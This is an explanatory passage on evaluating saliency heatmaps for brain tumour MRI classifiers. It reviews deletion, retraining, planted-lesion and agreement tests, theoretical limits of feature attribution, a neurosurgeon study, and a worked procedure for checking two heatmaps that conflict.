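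*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that uninformative, noise-like heatmaps can score very well on these tests, because the heatmaps from before and after scrambling barely resemble each other. It also points out that scrambling from the output backwards leaves the earlier layers intact. Feature maps with large values are likely to affect the output strongly even under a random classifier, so a faithful heatmap may keep some of its shape. The correlation of 0.55 for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny is therefore not clear evidence of a fault. Some of it could also come from the empty background, which raises rank correlations over a whole scan.

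### Deleting the highlighted regions

A deletion test measures whether the highlighted regions matter to the network's output. Researchers remove parts of a scan one after another, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and record the output at each step. If the heatmap ranks the parts well, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve of recorded outputs is small. An insertion test adds the parts to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a large area is better.

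The earlier network's glioma score is capped at 1, with a signal of 1 from the rim and 0.5 from the swelling. Deleting the rim first lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and then deleting the swelling lowers it to 0, which gives an area under the curve of 0.5. Deleting the swelling first leaves the score at 1, and it drops to 0 only when the rim is deleted too, which gives an area of 0.75. A smaller area is better in this test, so ranking the rim first is better.

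Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all rank the rim first on this network, so all three get 0.5, although they divide the credit differently. The test uses only the order of the parts, so it can't show which division is right. On the network that needs both signs, the score drops to zero whichever region is removed first, so the test can't distinguish between the two orders.

Jin and colleagues deleted features in the order given by each of their 16 methods and tracked accuracy on the test set. They then compared the area under each accuracy curve with the area for random deletion. LIME scored highest, with a difference of 0.37, followed by a sampling method for Shapley values (0.35) and feature ablation, which removes one superpixel at a time (0.30). Integrated Gradients scored 0.17 and the plain gradient 0.05.

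Jin and colleagues call these scores low, but whether they are low depends on how far accuracy could fall. A network still gives a label to a blank scan, and some of those labels will be correct. If accuracy started at 88%, about the average of their glioma network, and could not fall below 50%, the largest possible difference would be 0.38, and LIME's score would be close to perfect. If accuracy could fall to 20%, the largest possible difference would be 0.68.

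The test also favours the three leading methods, because they build their heatmaps by hiding parts of the scan, which is much the same operation as the test. What fills the hidden parts may add to this advantage. Feature ablation, which filled them with zeros, scored 0.30, while occlusion, which filled them with random noise, scored 0.13. The two methods also hide parts of different shapes, so the filling may not be the cause of the difference in scores.

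A more basic weakness, shared with occlusion, is that the output may fall because the holes make the image unlike those the model was trained on, rather than because evidence was removed.

### Retraining after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way round the problem of unfamiliar holes. In this procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the hottest pixels, say the top 30%, with an average value. They then train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the training images also contain holes, those in the test images should no longer be unfamiliar. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing as many pixels at random and retraining, the heatmaps had marked information that the task needs.

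But the result describes the new network, while the heatmap was meant to explain the original one. Suppose the rim and the swelling always appear together, and the original network used only the rim. A faithful heatmap would mark the rim. With the rim removed, the new network could learn from the swelling and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a bad score. The position of a hole can also reveal the tumour type, since a hole at the base of the brain suggests a pituitary tumour.

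Asare's masking experiments show the difference that retraining makes, although they were not a ROAR test. On images with the brain blanked out, classifiers newly trained on such images did far better than the original tumour networks. A retrained network may therefore use information that the original network did not.

Retraining is also expensive. Testing 16 methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs each, would take 400 training runs.

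### Information curves

Information curves are a form of insertion test. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, applied them to a network trained on the Figshare dataset. They blurred each scan completely, then restored the pixels with the highest saliency step by step. At each step they measured how much information the image contained and ran the network on it. One curve plots accuracy against the amount of information, and the other plots the softmax probability against it.

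ScoreCAM had an area of 0.084 under the accuracy curve, and XRAI, which ranks whole regions, had 0.033. The other methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, were at or near zero.

These areas are too low to be ordinary averages of accuracy. Of the 307 scans in the network's test results, 143 showed a glioma, so a network that always answered "glioma" would be right 47% of the time and have an area of about 0.47 on an axis from 0 to 1.

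Plotting the median result across scans could produce such low figures. Each prediction is either right (1) or wrong (0), so the median stays at 0 until half of the predictions are right. If the scores were calculated this way, ScoreCAM's curve rose only once about 92% of the information had been restored, and a method that scored zero could still have reached 49% accuracy for much of the curve. The scores would then depend more on how badly the network classifies blurred scans than on the heatmaps.

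ScoreCAM may also have an advantage in this test because it works in a similar way. It weights each feature map by the network's output when the scan shows mainly the area that the map highlights.

Restoring pixels at random scored 0.705 on the probability curve, better than every attribution method. ScoreCAM scored 0.579, XRAI 0.574 and Guided Integrated Gradients 0.536. Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random selection may have included some critical regions, and they warn that the measure is unstable.

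Chance seems an unlikely explanation for an average over more than 1,300 samples. The way they measured information may be a better one. They used the entropy of the image's brightness values:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness level $i$. The formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so an image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit whether the halves are neatly divided or the pixels are scrambled. Sharp pixels scattered over the whole head therefore needn't count as more information than the same pixels in one patch, although they give the network a rough sketch of the entire scan. The original version of the test, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, used the compressed image's file size, which does depend on how the pixels are arranged.

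### Removing a whole sequence

Four MRI sequences have only 16 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. Jin and colleagues measured their glioma network's accuracy for every combination, setting the missing sequences to zero, and used the results to calculate each sequence's Shapley value, a measure of its importance. They then compared the ranking of sequences by Shapley value with the ranking by total heat.

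The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Four sequences form six pairs, so a heatmap that puts one pair in the wrong order scores 0.67. Gradient times input averaged 0.87, Guided Grad-CAM 0.81 and Integrated Gradients 0.73, but feature ablation averaged only 0.27.

This tests faithfulness fairly directly, and several methods did well. However, it is too coarse to show which part of the FLAIR image mattered, and a scan with a sequence set to zero is again an unusual input. The test also compares a single patient's heatmap with an order of importance based on the whole test set, although the network may rely on different sequences in different patients.

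### Planted tumours

Researchers can build a dataset in which only one feature is fully reliable, so that they don't have to guess what a network used. Jin and colleagues used a generator to make artificial tumours in brain scans, round ones for lower-grade glioma and irregular ones for high-grade glioma. The shape always matched the label on contrast-enhanced T1 and matched it 70% of the time on FLAIR, while the other two sequences contained no clue to the label. A network trained on these scans reached about 96% accuracy.

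They then checked which sequence the network had learned to use. On test images where contrast-enhanced T1 showed the right shape and FLAIR the wrong one, the network was 99% accurate. With the roles reversed, its accuracy was 0%. A network that ignored both sequences would have been right about half the time, so 0% means that it followed contrast-enhanced T1 every time. (FLAIR could still have had a small influence. A network that gave it a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for contrast-enhanced T1, would get the same results.)

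The correct heatmap should therefore mark the tumour on contrast-enhanced T1. Of the 16 methods, Guided Backpropagation had the highest average MSFI, at 0.49, followed by Guided Grad-CAM at 0.42. Integrated Gradients scored 0.22, LIME 0.05 and Grad-CAM 0.02. Scores also varied widely between scans. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.19, almost as large as the average.

Only contrast-enhanced T1 has weight here, so MSFI is the share of that sequence's heat that lies inside the tumour. A uniform heatmap would score the tumour's share of the image. If the tumours filled 5% of the image, LIME would score at chance level and Guided Backpropagation at about ten times chance. Heat on the other three sequences doesn't affect the score, so a heatmap could put most of its heat on FLAIR and still score perfectly.

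The mask may also be too strict a test. The network had to tell round tumours from irregular ones, and the evidence for that lies along the edge, so highlighting just outside the outline could be faithful even though it counts as a miss.

The two best methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both failed the scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation tends to reproduce strong edges whatever the later layers have learned. If the planted tumours have clear edges, such a method will highlight the tumours even when the network doesn't use them. Planted evidence is therefore a fair test only if researchers also measure how well a method does without a trained network.

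### Artificial lesions with a control

Oliveira and colleagues included such controls. They added three to five artificial lesions to T1 slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions resemble the small bright spots common in ageing brains and do not look like tumours. Each slice contained either regular or irregular lesions, and the network had to identify which type. The researchers defined the two types by compactness, the area of a lesion divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square 0.79. Regular lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

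The score was the share of the heatmap's $n$ hottest pixels that lay inside the lesions, where $n$ was the number of lesion pixels in the slice. For comparison, Oliveira and colleagues also scored heatmaps from a network with random weights and the output of two simple edge detectors. If an attribution method scores no better than an edge detector, its score is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

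The methods differed greatly on the same network, even on the 2,371 slices that every trained network classified correctly. For any one method, individual heatmaps ranged from very good to very poor, so a good average gives a doctor little assurance about a single patient's heatmap.

A network's earlier training also affected its heatmaps. Some networks were first trained on ordinary photographs, and others were first trained to predict a person's sex from brain MRI. Oliveira and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy and found that those first trained on MRI gave better heatmaps. Deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backpropagation, produced a regular grid over the whole brain on the networks first trained on photographs.

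A faithful heatmap can get a low score in this benchmark. All the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so the network needs to examine only one. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one, a perfectly faithful heatmap marks a quarter of the lesion pixels. The rest of its $n$ hottest pixels could all fall outside the lesions, so the score could be as low as 0.25.

Oliveira and colleagues also count heat on healthy tissue as an error, though they point out that their networks may use such tissue to cancel out the background, as with the suppressor pixel in the earlier example. Heat there would faithfully show what the network used, but it would not mark a sign of the lesion type, which is what the benchmark tests for.

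### When the tests disagree

The tests conflict with one another almost as much as the heatmaps do. The table shows results for ten of the 16 methods that Jin and colleagues tested. The last column gives the neurosurgeons' average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Planted tumours | Deletion | Order of sequences | Surgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
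| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.16 | none | 0.0 |

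LIME is the best of all 16 methods in the deletion test and among the worst on planted tumours. Over the full set of methods, the rank correlation between these two tests is about zero. The surgeons liked SmoothGrad best, although only 3% of its heat on the decisive sequence fell inside the planted tumours. (Grad-CAM has no score for the order of sequences because it gives one heatmap for all four.)

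However, the tests may not have examined the same network. The planted-tumour scores come from a network that classified single artificial slices, while the scores for the order of sequences come from the network for real BraTS volumes. Jin and colleagues don't state which network they used for the deletion test. It was probably the BraTS network, because the mask scores they report with that test closely follow the BraTS results. If so, part of the conflict could come from comparing a flat image with a volume, or a network that depends on one sequence with one that uses several.

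Even on a single network, deletion would measure how well a heatmap ranks the parts of a scan, while the planted-tumour score would measure how much of the heat is in the right place. A heatmap that gives a small tumour a value of 1 and every other pixel 0.9 ranks the pixels perfectly, but nearly all of its heat is outside the tumour. LIME could produce a similar result because its superpixels are large, and the hottest one could contain a lot of healthy tissue as well as the tumour.

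### A worked judgement: heat at the border

DINOv2-L's heatmaps in Asare's study show how to weigh several tests together. In 40 scans, 41.5% of the Grad-CAM heat was in the outer tenth of the image. The heatmaps changed when Asare scrambled the network, but stayed stable when slight noise was added to the scan, with a correlation of 0.98. Taken alone, the heatmaps suggest that the network classifies tumours by the edges of the image.

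The masking experiments make that unlikely. Blanking everything outside the brain lowered accuracy from 94.75% to 94.38%, a net loss of six images out of 1,600, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). EfficientNetV2-M lost more, 1.1 percentage points, although only 0.5% of its Grad-CAM heat was at the border. With the brain blanked out, DINOv2-L classified 32% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. That gap is too large to be chance over 1,600 images, so the network did get some information from what remained, but far too little to explain an accuracy of 95%.

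DINOv2-L can therefore classify most of these scans without the background. The occlusion maps fit this conclusion better than the Grad-CAM maps do, because far more of their heat falls in the tumour. The border highlights are not good evidence that the network relied on the pixels beneath them.

Highlights near the image border may correctly show which patch tokens the network uses, if it stores information about the brain in the tokens there. Blanking the border pixels would not remove that information. The heatmap could then be faithful to the tokens but still mislead readers about which parts of the scan matter.

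The masking experiments also don't rule out some real use of the border, because the border zone and the background are different areas. In a closely cropped scan, the outer tenth of the image can include scalp, skull or even brain. Asare found the brain by its brightness and filled in the holes, a method that may often keep the skull and scalp as well. Blanking the background would then leave any clues in those tissues untouched.

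Accuracy can also miss a region's influence on the network. Grad-CAM explains the class score, and the background could raise that score in every scan without changing any predicted label. The network might also use the background as a second source of evidence that it doesn't need when the brain is visible.

The result for the background alone is the hardest to interpret, because a head scan with the brain blacked out is a very unusual input. The network may have failed because the background contains little useful information, or because the blacked-out area itself caused errors. The remaining outline of the brain could also account for some of the 32%.

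A better experiment would use the same 40 scans and record the class score as well as the label. Instead of blacking out the outer tenth of each scan, the researcher could replace it with the border of a scan from another class, matched for viewing plane and head size. A second swap, using a border from another scan of the same class, would show how much the swap itself affects the network's output. If the glioma score fell only when the border came from another class, the network would be using the border after all.

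## Does agreement between methods make a region trustworthy?

Faithfulness tests take work and can contradict one another. An easier check is to run several attribution methods and trust the regions that all of them highlight. A reasonable argument for this is that the methods have different weaknesses. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, LIME's results vary with its random samples, and Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. If all three highlight the enhancing rim, no single one of these weaknesses can fully explain why.

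Agreement also has a practical benefit, because when methods agree, it matters less which one a user picks (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*).

Two recent brain tumour papers rely on several methods at once. One of them, *BrainFusionNet*, applies LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to a classifier with 98% accuracy and describes this as validation. The accuracy shows that the network classifies its test images well, but the heatmaps could still be wrong or conflict with each other.

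McGonagle, Farrelly and Curran (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue instead that the methods complement one another. Their network separates tumour from non-tumour with 91% accuracy on BraTS 2021. They use Grad-CAM for the broad region, SHAP for the size of each contribution, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, for pixel-level detail. They conclude that the combination explains more than any single method because it picked out both whole tumours and tumours only partly visible in a slice. Picking out the tumour makes the combined explanation plausible, but doesn't show that it is more faithful. Still, their approach doesn't need the methods to agree pixel by pixel, which is sensible when one map is coarse and another fine.

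### Agreement counts only if the errors are independent

Suppose a method highlights 80% of the regions that a network uses and, by mistake, 20% of those it doesn't use. If the network uses half of the candidate regions, a highlighted region has an 80% chance of being one of them. Now add another method with the same error rates. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the network uses a region they both highlight is

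$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=94\%$$

If the added method always copies the original one, the chance stays at 80%. If it copies half the time and produces an independent result the rest of the time, the chance is 86%.

Attribution methods can make the same mistake for many reasons. Two methods with a black baseline can both miss a black necrotic core. LIME and SHAP both hide parts of the scan, so both may react to the edges of the hidden area, and if they use the same superpixels, they also share the superpixels' boundaries. Grad-CAM works from a layer inside the network, so agreement between Grad-CAM and LIME should count for more than agreement between SHAP and LIME. Even then, Grad-CAM and LIME might both highlight the tumour simply because it is bright and compact.

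A researcher can estimate how much of the agreement comes from the image alone by comparing LIME's heatmap for the trained network with Grad-CAM's heatmap for a copy with random weights. Any correlation between the two heatmaps can't come from what the network learned.

### Related formulas give related answers

Agreement can mean little when two methods are closely related. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, the study of cognition mentioned earlier, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of at least 0.96 with gradient times input, but in one model its correlation with the plain gradient was −0.35.

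The study used a baseline of zero, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each input by its average slope along the path, while gradient times input multiplies the same input by its slope at the end of the path. The shared input alone creates some agreement. If the inputs and both sets of slopes were unrelated random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the sizes of the two products would still correlate at about 0.39.

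Both methods also use a fixed baseline, so neither assigns any importance to a measurement of zero, which for this study's continuous measurements stood for a typical value in the training data. Checking whether the methods agree can't reveal this error, because both make it.

*Brain-Behavior Modeling* then rescales the attribution sizes from each of the three methods to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A measurement that scores 1 on Integrated Gradients and gradient times input but 0 on the plain gradient gets 0.67. One with the opposite scores gets 0.33. The two related methods together therefore have twice the weight of the third. The paper takes the direction of each effect from Integrated Gradients alone, so the average can't show when the methods disagree about sign. The paper correctly calls the result a descriptive summary and not an independent validation.

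Krishna and colleagues found the same grouping on a table of data about criminal defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This fits Han and colleagues' account, in which the gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect per unit of input and the other two measure the effect of the whole input. A vote among these four methods would be tied, and adding another method similar to either pair would decide it.

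Explanation methods can also mislead when they all agree. In the earlier network that needs both signs of a tumour, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all assign the rim zero importance, because the swelling is the weaker signal and limits the score. Yet removing the rim would cut the score from 0.5 to 0, so the three zeros do not mean that the rim is irrelevant.

### When averaging heatmaps helps

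Averaging works well when the heatmaps are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Suppose each of $n$ heatmaps has an error of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two correlate at $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging nine heatmaps with independent errors reduces the error to a third of a single heatmap's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 75%, and adding more heatmaps cannot bring it below 71%.

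Averaging works well for LIME runs with different random seeds, since averaging four runs halves the sampling error of a single run. It doesn't correct errors that are the same in every run, such as those caused by a superpixel that covers half of the tumour and some healthy tissue.

Averaging different methods can combine measures of different things. For the network with the capped score, occlusion gives 0.5 for the rim and 0 for the swelling, which are the drops in the score when each is removed. Integrated Gradients gives 0.67 and 0.33, which are their shares of the score's rise from the baseline. The averages are about 0.58 and 0.17, and it is hard to say what the swelling's 0.17 measures.

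Averaging one method over several baselines is easier to interpret. In the rim-and-core example, the black baseline gave (0.9, −0.1) and the mid-grey one (0.4, 0.4). Their average, (0.65, 0.15), is exactly what a dark grey baseline halfway between them would give, because that network simply adds up its evidence. On any network, the average is the mean contribution compared with a stated set of baselines. It helps to check the signs before averaging, because the core's average is positive even though the core counted against glioma in the comparison with the black baseline.

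### Training a network so that its explanations agree

Researchers can also change the network instead of the heatmaps. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to be accurate and, at the same time, to produce similar attributions from the gradient and Integrated Gradients. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the prediction error, $D$ measures the disagreement between the two explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that disagreement. $D$ combines the correlation between the two sets of attributions with the correlation between their ranks.

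The researchers tested this on three tabular datasets, on bank marketing, housing and electricity. On the housing data with $\lambda=0.5$, the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked 96% of pairs of inputs in the same order, up from 87% with ordinary training. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On the electricity data, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

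Schwarzschild and colleagues added inputs of pure noise to the data to check whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these inputs among its top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. Consensus training therefore didn't make useless inputs appear more often in the explanations. But the test can't show whether a method ranks the useful inputs correctly, which is the harder problem when a network might use the rim, the swelling or both.

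The gain in agreement seems to come partly from simpler networks. As $\lambda$ increased, the networks behaved more like weighted sums, for which several methods give identical explanations. Simplicity can't fully explain the gain, because another technique made the networks similarly simple without improving agreement.

If a hospital already uses a tumour classifier whose heatmaps conflict, training a replacement in this way to produce matching heatmaps doesn't explain the classifier in use. A low value of $D$ also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. On the network that needs both signs, the gradient gives (0, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0.5). These correlate perfectly, so there would be no disagreement for the training to correct. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that better consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

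### A theorem about what attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more fundamental reason not to rely on agreement. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the network's output for the scan and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the network just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

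The theorem concerns questions about how the network behaves near the actual scan, such as whether slightly brightening a region would raise the glioma score. It assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the network belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and almost any other way outside it, a condition that ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet.

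Two made-up networks illustrate this problem. Both compute a glioma score from the brightness of a single region, which is 0.6 in the scan. Network A's score stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.2, then rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 of brightness. Network B's score rises at that rate from a brightness of 0 (black) to 0.5, then falls at the same rate. Both networks therefore score 0 for a black region and 0.4 for the scan.

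Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion all give the region a credit of 0.4 on both networks when the baseline is black. But if the region brightens to 0.7, network A's score rises to 0.5 and network B's falls to 0.3. This difference can't be predicted from the credits, which are the same for both networks. It can be predicted from the plain gradient, which is 1 for network A and −1 for network B.

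Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart. Suppose someone uses the credit to decide whether a network's score would rise or fall. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of being right about a network whose score rises, and specificity the lowest chance of being right about one whose score falls. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

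So a rule that is right at least 70% of the time about every rising network is right at most 30% of the time about some falling network. No rule based on the credits can guarantee a better trade-off than tossing a coin, which is right 50% of the time about both kinds.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to the input. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, however, so they don't show how well the methods predict the effect of changing a whole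 tumour rim.

The theorem has a limited scope. It doesn't make the credits wrong as an account of the difference between the scan and the baseline. It doesn't apply to networks that are plain weighted sums, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for very small changes, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail even for those. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM and occlusion, because they lack completeness, but that isn't evidence in their favour. Extra knowledge about how a network was trained could still make the credits informative.

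*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that crediting inputs individually can fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs, and proposes crediting groups instead. For a tumour, that could mean one number for the rim and swelling together. This avoids dividing credit arbitrarily between them, but it can't settle a dispute about which of the two the network used.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the network many times on suitably altered inputs. For example, someone who wants to know whether brightening a region raises the score can brighten it and compare the scores before and after.

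### How people deal with conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results disagree.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7%.

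Fourteen of the participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness or something like it. Choosing by intuition is especially risky with a brain scan, because it favours whichever heatmap highlights the tumour, whether or not the network used that region.

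It is also unclear how much a doctor gains from even one heatmap. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas on 25 scans. The surgeons graded each scan first on their own, again after seeing a network's prediction, and a third time after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The network alone was right on 88.0% of the scans.

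| Information available | Surgeons' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction made a clear difference (p = 0.002), but the heatmap's extra 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The surgeons changed 44 of 759 answers after seeing the prediction, always to match the network, and 36 of those changes were correct. They changed only 13 answers after seeing the heatmap, 9 of them correctly.

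A useful heatmap should help a surgeon notice when the network is wrong, but there was little sign that these did. After the surgeons saw the heatmaps, the number of answers on which the surgeon and the network were both wrong fell only from 47 to 46. One surgeon was confused because the heatmap highlighted what might be dead tissue in one place but not a larger area of it elsewhere. A matching heatmap from another method would not have explained this difference.

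The heatmap may have helped less because the surgeons saw it only after answering twice, when they may have been reluctant to change their minds. Jin and colleagues suggest comparing this order with one in which the explanation comes first. A different heatmap might also have helped more. They chose SmoothGrad as the most truthful of 16 methods, but it did badly on the planted tumours described earlier.

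### A procedure for two conflicting heatmaps

When two heatmaps conflict, testing the network directly is more informative than adding a third heatmap. In this invented example, a network that takes all four MRI sequences gives a scan a glioma score of 4.0. LIME highlights the enhancing rim most strongly, while Integrated Gradients highlights a patch of swelling of the same size.

The researcher first writes down the question: how far would the glioma score fall if this region looked like healthy tissue? This wording specifies the output (the score, not the probability), the kind of change (removal, not slight brightening) and the comparison (healthy tissue, not black pixels).

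Next, the researcher matches the settings. LIME had filled each superpixel with its own average and shown only positive weights, while Integrated Gradients had used a baseline of zeros and shown absolute values. Both now explain the glioma score and use the average brightness of healthy brain tissue as the fill value or baseline, leaving the air around the head unchanged. The researcher sums the Integrated Gradients credits across the four sequences and within each LIME superpixel, keeps the signs and uses one colour scale. The rank correlation inside the brain rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so much of the conflict came from the settings. But LIME still ranks the rim first, while Integrated Gradients ranks the swelling first.

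The researcher then varies the settings to see whether this remaining conflict is stable. LIME ranks the rim first in three of five runs with 300 altered copies, and in all five with 2,000. Raising the number of steps in Integrated Gradients from 50 to 300 barely changes the heatmap, and the credits add up to within 1% of the correct total. The swelling also still ranks first with a blurred baseline. Calculation error is therefore an unlikely cause of the conflict.

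The researcher then replaces each region with two different fills in turn and records the fall in the score. The first fill is a flat patch with the average brightness of healthy tissue in each sequence, and the second is tissue copied from the mirror position on the healthy side. For comparison, the researcher does the same to 100 random regions of equal size and similar shape elsewhere in the brain. The table also shows what happens when the rim has already been removed.

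| What the researcher removes | Fall in score, flat patch | Fall in score, mirrored tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Rim | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swelling | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Random region (95 of 100 fall by less than this) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Swelling, with the rim already gone | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Random region, with the rim already gone (95 of 100 fall by less than this) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The rim matters, since removing it lowers the score by far more than removing almost any random region, whichever fill the researcher uses. Once the rim is gone, the swelling clearly matters too, which suggests that the network can partly substitute one sign for the other, as the earlier network with the capped score could.

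The swelling's effect while the rim is still present is less certain. Replacing the swelling with a flat patch lowers the score slightly more than most random patches, but replacing it with mirrored tissue has almost no effect. The flat patch itself may be lowering the score, or the mirrored tissue may contain something that also raises the glioma score. Testing more fills might settle this, provided the fill isn't chosen because it supports a preferred heatmap.

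The random regions are also an imperfect control. Replacing healthy tissue with healthy-looking tissue changes the scan less than replacing a bright rim does, so some of the rim's larger effect may come from the size of the change. The researcher could check this by changing the brightness of random regions as much as replacing the rim does.

The test takes about 400 runs of the network, fewer than half of the 1,000 that LIME makes by default. In an honest caption, the researcher would write that the score depended on the rim, that the swelling mattered when the rim was missing, and that the two fills gave different results for the swelling when the rim was present. The researcher would add that Integrated Gradients still ranked the swelling above the rim under matched settings, and that removing one region at a time did not support this order with either fill.
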